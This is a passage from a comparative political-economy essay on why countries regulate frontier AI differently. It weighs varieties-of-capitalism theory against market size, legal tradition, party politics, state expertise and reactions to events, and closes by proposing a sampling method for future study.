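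A random sample also has a drawback, because it gives an obscure risk the same weight as climate change. Someone studying frontier AI might reasonably care more about prominent risks, since AI has become one. Still, the two studies together suggest that Vogel found a real shift but overstated how general it was. Even a modest shift counts against the idea that a country's type determines how strict it is.

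Regulatory style seems to last, but it does not follow the division between liberal and coordinated economies. This is a problem for defenders of Hall and Soskice, who might reply that the theory is about how governments regulate, not how strictly. Vogel's earlier book, *National Styles of Regulation* (1986), compared environmental policy in Britain and the United States, the two largest liberal economies. British inspectors negotiated quietly with companies and seldom prosecuted, whereas American regulators relied on detailed rules and fought companies in court. AISI's private exchanges with developers and the American states' lawsuits against OpenAI show much the same contrast forty years later.

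### Rival ways to predict AI policy

An alternative explanation is whether a country hosts frontier developers. The Tony Blair Institute's *How Leaders in the Global South Can Devise AI Regulation That Enables Innovation* argues that makers and takers of technology have fundamentally different interests in regulation. A government might regulate domestic developers lightly because they bring in jobs and taxes, and be stricter with foreign ones. This fits American federal policy before 2026 and France's early opposition to binding rules on foundation models. It does not fit China, which hosts many developers and regulates them, or Canada, Australia and Switzerland, which host few and mostly leave them alone.

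Market size may explain those exceptions. A company that dislikes Swiss rules can leave Switzerland and lose little, but leaving the EU or China would be expensive. The largest markets have most of the binding rules, counting the three American states. South Korea, with about 52 million people, is the main exception. It has a binding law, but one so lenient that few companies would leave over it. Japan is a large market with light regulation, though its new bill would bring it closer to the pattern. Market size probably fits best of the predictors here, but a large market only makes strict rules possible and doesn't make a government want them.

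Legal tradition may also explain why countries govern AI differently. *Developing a Flexible, Innovation-Focused US Approach to AI Governance*, by the National Taxpayers Union, an American group that campaigns for lower taxes, contrasts the EU's detailed, anticipatory legislation with broad principles that regulators and courts apply case by case. It associates the European style with civil-law countries, whose law rests on comprehensive codes. This explanation is hard to separate from Hall and Soskice's theory, because all six of their liberal economies have mainly common-law systems and none of their ten coordinated economies does. Japan and California are exceptions to both explanations, since Japan began with guidance and California wrote a detailed statute.

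The party in power does not explain much about how these countries govern AI. A Conservative prime minister, Rishi Sunak, created AISI in 2023, and a Labour government has expanded it. Canada's Liberals proposed a binding law in 2022 and later favoured a lighter approach. In the United States, the change from Biden to Trump made a large difference, but so did the change in Trump's own officials after Mythos.

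State expertise seems to affect which governments developers will show an unreleased model to, and how quickly officials understand it. It does not predict whether a country has binding law. Britain has the best-funded testing institute in the table and no binding law, while South Korea has the law but was still setting up its institute's legal basis in January. Flexible labour markets may help governments build expertise. Several leaders of Britain's AI Security Institute previously ran teams at OpenAI or Google DeepMind, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. But the United States has an even more flexible labour market and spends far less on its equivalent, CAISI. Britain's lead owes more to Sunak's decision to fund the institute after a meeting with the heads of three AI companies.

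Governments of every type also reacted to the same events. Within eight months of the Mythos announcement, the White House had ordered voluntary reviews, Japan had outlined penalties, and South Korea had planned a task force on superintelligence. This roughly fits Vogel's emphasis on public alarm. Such quick policy changes also make any snapshot unreliable. A table from March 2026 would have shown Japan and the American government as more relaxed than they are now.

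### What a dozen countries can settle

These cases are too few to decide between the explanations. Economic type and the five rival explanations make six factors. Even if each factor had only two values, such as a large or small market, there would be 64 possible combinations, and a dozen countries can represent at most 12. The countries also copy one another and respond to the same American models, so they are not independent tests.

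Small changes in classification can also reverse the result. Without South Korea, no coordinated economy outside the EU has written its own binding frontier law. If Switzerland counts as liberal, as Schneider and Paunescu's data suggested, the remaining coordinated countries look more alike. The comparison can rule out a strong version of prediction 5, in which a country's type is enough to predict its AI policy, but not a weaker version in which type has some influence that treaties, market size and sudden alarm often outweigh.

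A better test would use the method of Hammitt and colleagues. Researchers could list several hundred specific AI measures, such as a deadline for reporting a model's escape or a right to inspect its training records, and draw a random sample. Each year they could record which countries have the sampled measures and how they enforce them. This would show whether Japan and Germany grow more alike over time or whether each follows the largest market nearby.
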